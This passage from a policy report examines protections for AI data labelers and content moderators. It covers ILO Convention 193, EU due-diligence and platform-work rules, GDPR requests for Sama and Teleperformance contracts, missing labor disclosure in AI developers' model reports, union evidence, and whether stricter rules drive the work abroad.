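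De Stefano (2026), a labor lawyer who helped the workers' side during the negotiations, argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that the right to leave should let an online worker stop viewing harmful content without punishment. His reading is reasonable for someone who panics during a violent video. It is harder to apply when, as is usual, each image does a little damage and the illness appears months later, because no single image is an "imminent" danger.

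Protection is less certain for workers at outsourcing firms. The treaty defines a platform as a company that uses automated decision-making to organize or facilitate work at a customer's request. Outlier, which hands out labeling tasks through its website, almost certainly fits this definition. If such a platform gets workers from another firm, that firm counts as an intermediary under the treaty, and the workers keep their protection.

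But a contractor's employee who moderates posts for Meta may not be working for a "platform" in this sense. Her lawyer could argue that Meta's software assigns each post automatically, and Meta could reply that it is buying a service for its own use. Digital Watch and other observers describe the treaty as covering data work, which is right for online platforms but does not settle whether the treaty covers her work for Meta.

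Even where the treaty applies, it requires governments only to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries, not to make both liable. A country could probably ratify it and still make the outsourcing firm liable for most of the workers' claims, as Kenya's bill would.

*Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention* (Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues, 2026) asked for five changes to the draft before the vote. The final text does not mention mental health, limit secrecy agreements, count waiting and training as paid time, or let workers carry their work history to another platform. It only partly meets the fifth request, a stronger right to have a person review rejected tasks. Workers can ask for a review when a platform withholds money it owes them, but a platform may claim that it owes nothing for work it rejected.

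The treaty takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, and binds only countries that ratify. No country appears to have ratified it by early December 2026, so it cannot take effect before December 2027. Unions in Mauritius met the labor minister in September to press for ratification, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* predicts that dozens of countries will ratify and that the United States will not. The ILO can investigate complaints but cannot fine anyone, so workers would depend on their own country's courts and inspectors.

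| Rule | AI companies and suppliers it reaches | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence directive, from 2029 | Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and the French contractor Teleperformance; probably OpenAI and Anthropic; Sama through its clients | Workers for smaller AI developers |
| Forced Labour Regulation, from December 2027 | Any company that sells chips or servers in the EU | Probably moderators and labelers, because it covers goods and not services |
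| Platform Work Directive, as countries adopt it | Outlier and similar platforms, for people working in the EU | Data workers in Kenya, India or the Philippines |
| Convention 193, not yet in force | Labeling platforms in countries that ratify it | Possibly employees of firms like Sama |
| Kenya's bill, if it becomes law | Local outsourcing firms | Clients such as Meta, which it would shield |

### Getting the facts out

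Publicizing penalties can improve safety cheaply. From 2009 the US workplace safety agency issued a press release whenever it proposed penalties above a set level, usually $40,000. Matthew Johnson, one of the economists who studied California's inspections, found in 2020 that one press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have. Employers evidently feared the attention of their workers and neighbors, though a little-known contractor has less reason to fear it.

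Data workers have trouble exposing bad conditions because many don't even have copies of their own contracts. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) found an unusual way to get them through the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people request the personal data an organization holds about them. Three former Teleperformance workers and two from Sama sent requests between November 2024 and March 2025. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has an office in the Netherlands.

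Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied. After the workers insisted, each handed over some documents, though Teleperformance gave one person a broken link and sent others to a payslip system that former staff could not use. Four of the five got a contract or appointment letter. No court has decided whether the GDPR covers an African employee's file in this way, so a company that refused outright might have won in court.

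One Teleperformance worker's papers listed his job as "Swahili customer service representative". When he was hired, he was told he would translate text, but he moderated content and trained new staff on potentially traumatic material. A Sama document described the job as helping "our community" and did not use the words "content moderation" or mention psychological risk. Sama's secrecy agreements lasted five years after the job ended and covered information about employees, which could stop workers from comparing conditions. Bonuses of up to 20 percent of pay depended on targets that the contracts did not state.

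The study covers only five people, some of them union leaders who helped write it, so it cannot establish how common these terms are. But the documents come from the companies, so they are stronger evidence in court than workers' memories. The documents also help explain why risk premiums in this work are low.

AI developers' own reports are even less informative. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues read 186 reports that developers published when they released models (*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, 2026). Only 15 of them, or 8 percent, covered the labor of data workers and moderators. The reviewers scored each report from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). On labor, Google and Cohere averaged 0.67, OpenAI 0.24, and Anthropic and Meta 0. All 33 models released between April and September 2025 scored 0 on labor.

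The reviewers may have missed some brief mentions. In its May 2025 report on Claude 4, Anthropic says it works only with data platforms that share its belief in fair pay, which seems to deserve a score of 1. But that statement includes no wages, hours or illness rates. Outside researchers can test a model for bias, but they can't count its labelers without the developer's help. One developer told the reviewers that companies run such evaluations when they help sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

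So far, AI safety law mostly doesn't move the risk to those who profit. The EU's AI Act treats many systems that manage employees as high-risk and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*. The Act protects people whose employers manage them with AI, including some data workers, but it doesn't limit what data workers see while training AI. Makers of high-risk systems must document how they labeled their data, but not what the labelers earned. California's 2025 law on leading AI models deals with catastrophic risks, and its whistleblower rules mainly protect employees who assess those risks, so it usually wouldn't protect a contractor who labels violent text.

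These laws could easily require more. A developer that already has to describe its safety testing could also report how many people did the work, in which countries, for what pay, and how many hours they spent on disturbing material. Publishing totals would not reveal trade secrets or identify anyone.

### Unions and voluntary standards

The best evidence that unions prevent serious accidents comes from American coal mines. Alison Morantz, a legal scholar at Stanford, found that between 1993 and 2010 unionized mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries than comparable nonunion mines, and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths. The unionized mines also reported more injuries of other kinds, perhaps because union members were less afraid to report them. A miner who can refuse to work under an unsafe roof without losing his job is safer, even if his employer would owe no more compensation for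 his death.

Moderators find it harder to organize. Tighanimine and colleagues report that Sama renewed one worker's contract for a single week. People on such terms had little reason to think a complaint would help. In 2025, moderators' unions from several countries formed an alliance and published eight protocols for safer work, which include limits on daily exposure, an end to unrealistic quotas, living wages, the right to organize, and counseling that continues after the job ends. The protocols would bind a company only if it signed an agreement that included them, similar to the one brands signed in Bangladesh.

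Ratings influence a company only if it cares about its reputation. Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford, scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama at first met none of Fairwork's standards. It then made 24 policy changes and scored 5 in 2023, but fell to 3 in the next review, according to Tighanimine and colleagues. These scores suggest that ratings can prompt real changes but that companies may not maintain them. Fairwork also relied on Sama's cooperation, and a company with more to hide could have refused.

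The Partnership on AI, a group that includes most of the large American developers, has advised its members since 2021 on how to buy data work. It recommends paying at least a local living wage, testing tasks before launch, giving clear instructions, and letting workers ask questions. OpenAI was a member when it hired Sama in 2021, but membership did not require it to check the take-home pay of Sama's workers. The advice is sensible and costs little to follow, but developers face no penalty for ignoring it.

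Large clients can still improve conditions quickly if they want to. Pidoux and colleagues cite research in outsourcing firms that found conditions could improve when clients demanded it. A developer could write the moderators' protocols into its contracts and pay the contractor enough to follow them. If the developer also let a union take it to arbitration, the arrangement would work much like the Accord.

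### Do stricter rules drive the work away?

The main objection to all these rules is that employers will move the work or buy machines, leaving poor workers without work. After the Accord, Bangladesh's garment exports rose from about $21.5 billion in the year to June 2013 to $34 billion six years later. Many small factories closed, and rising Chinese wages were sending orders to Bangladesh anyway, so the industry might have grown faster without the new rules. But the repairs did not make its clothes too expensive to sell.

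An experiment in 84 Bangladeshi factories gives more direct evidence. The economist Laura Boudreau worked with a parallel program, run by North American brands, that randomly chose which factories to push first to set up legally required worker safety committees. In results published in 2024, the factories pushed first obeyed the law better and improved somewhat on safety, with no sign of lower wages or employment. The committees cost little, so the result may not hold for expensive equipment.

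Data work is much easier to move than a garment factory because a labeling company needs only computers, an internet connection and people who know the right languages. Some of Meta's moderation went to Ghana after the lawsuits in Kenya, and Scale AI stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them, according to Tighanimine and colleagues. Neither case proves that stricter rules caused the move, but if one country raises its outsourcing firms' costs and others don't, the work could go elsewhere.

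A rule that applies wherever the buyer sells its product is harder to escape by moving the work. If Meta has to prevent harm to its moderators to do business in Europe, it gains much less by moving their work from Nairobi to Accra. It could still replace them with software, which is already far cheaper per post than even a Kenyan moderator. Higher labor costs would then speed up a replacement that is coming anyway, and the moderators would need severance pay and continued medical care more than job protection.
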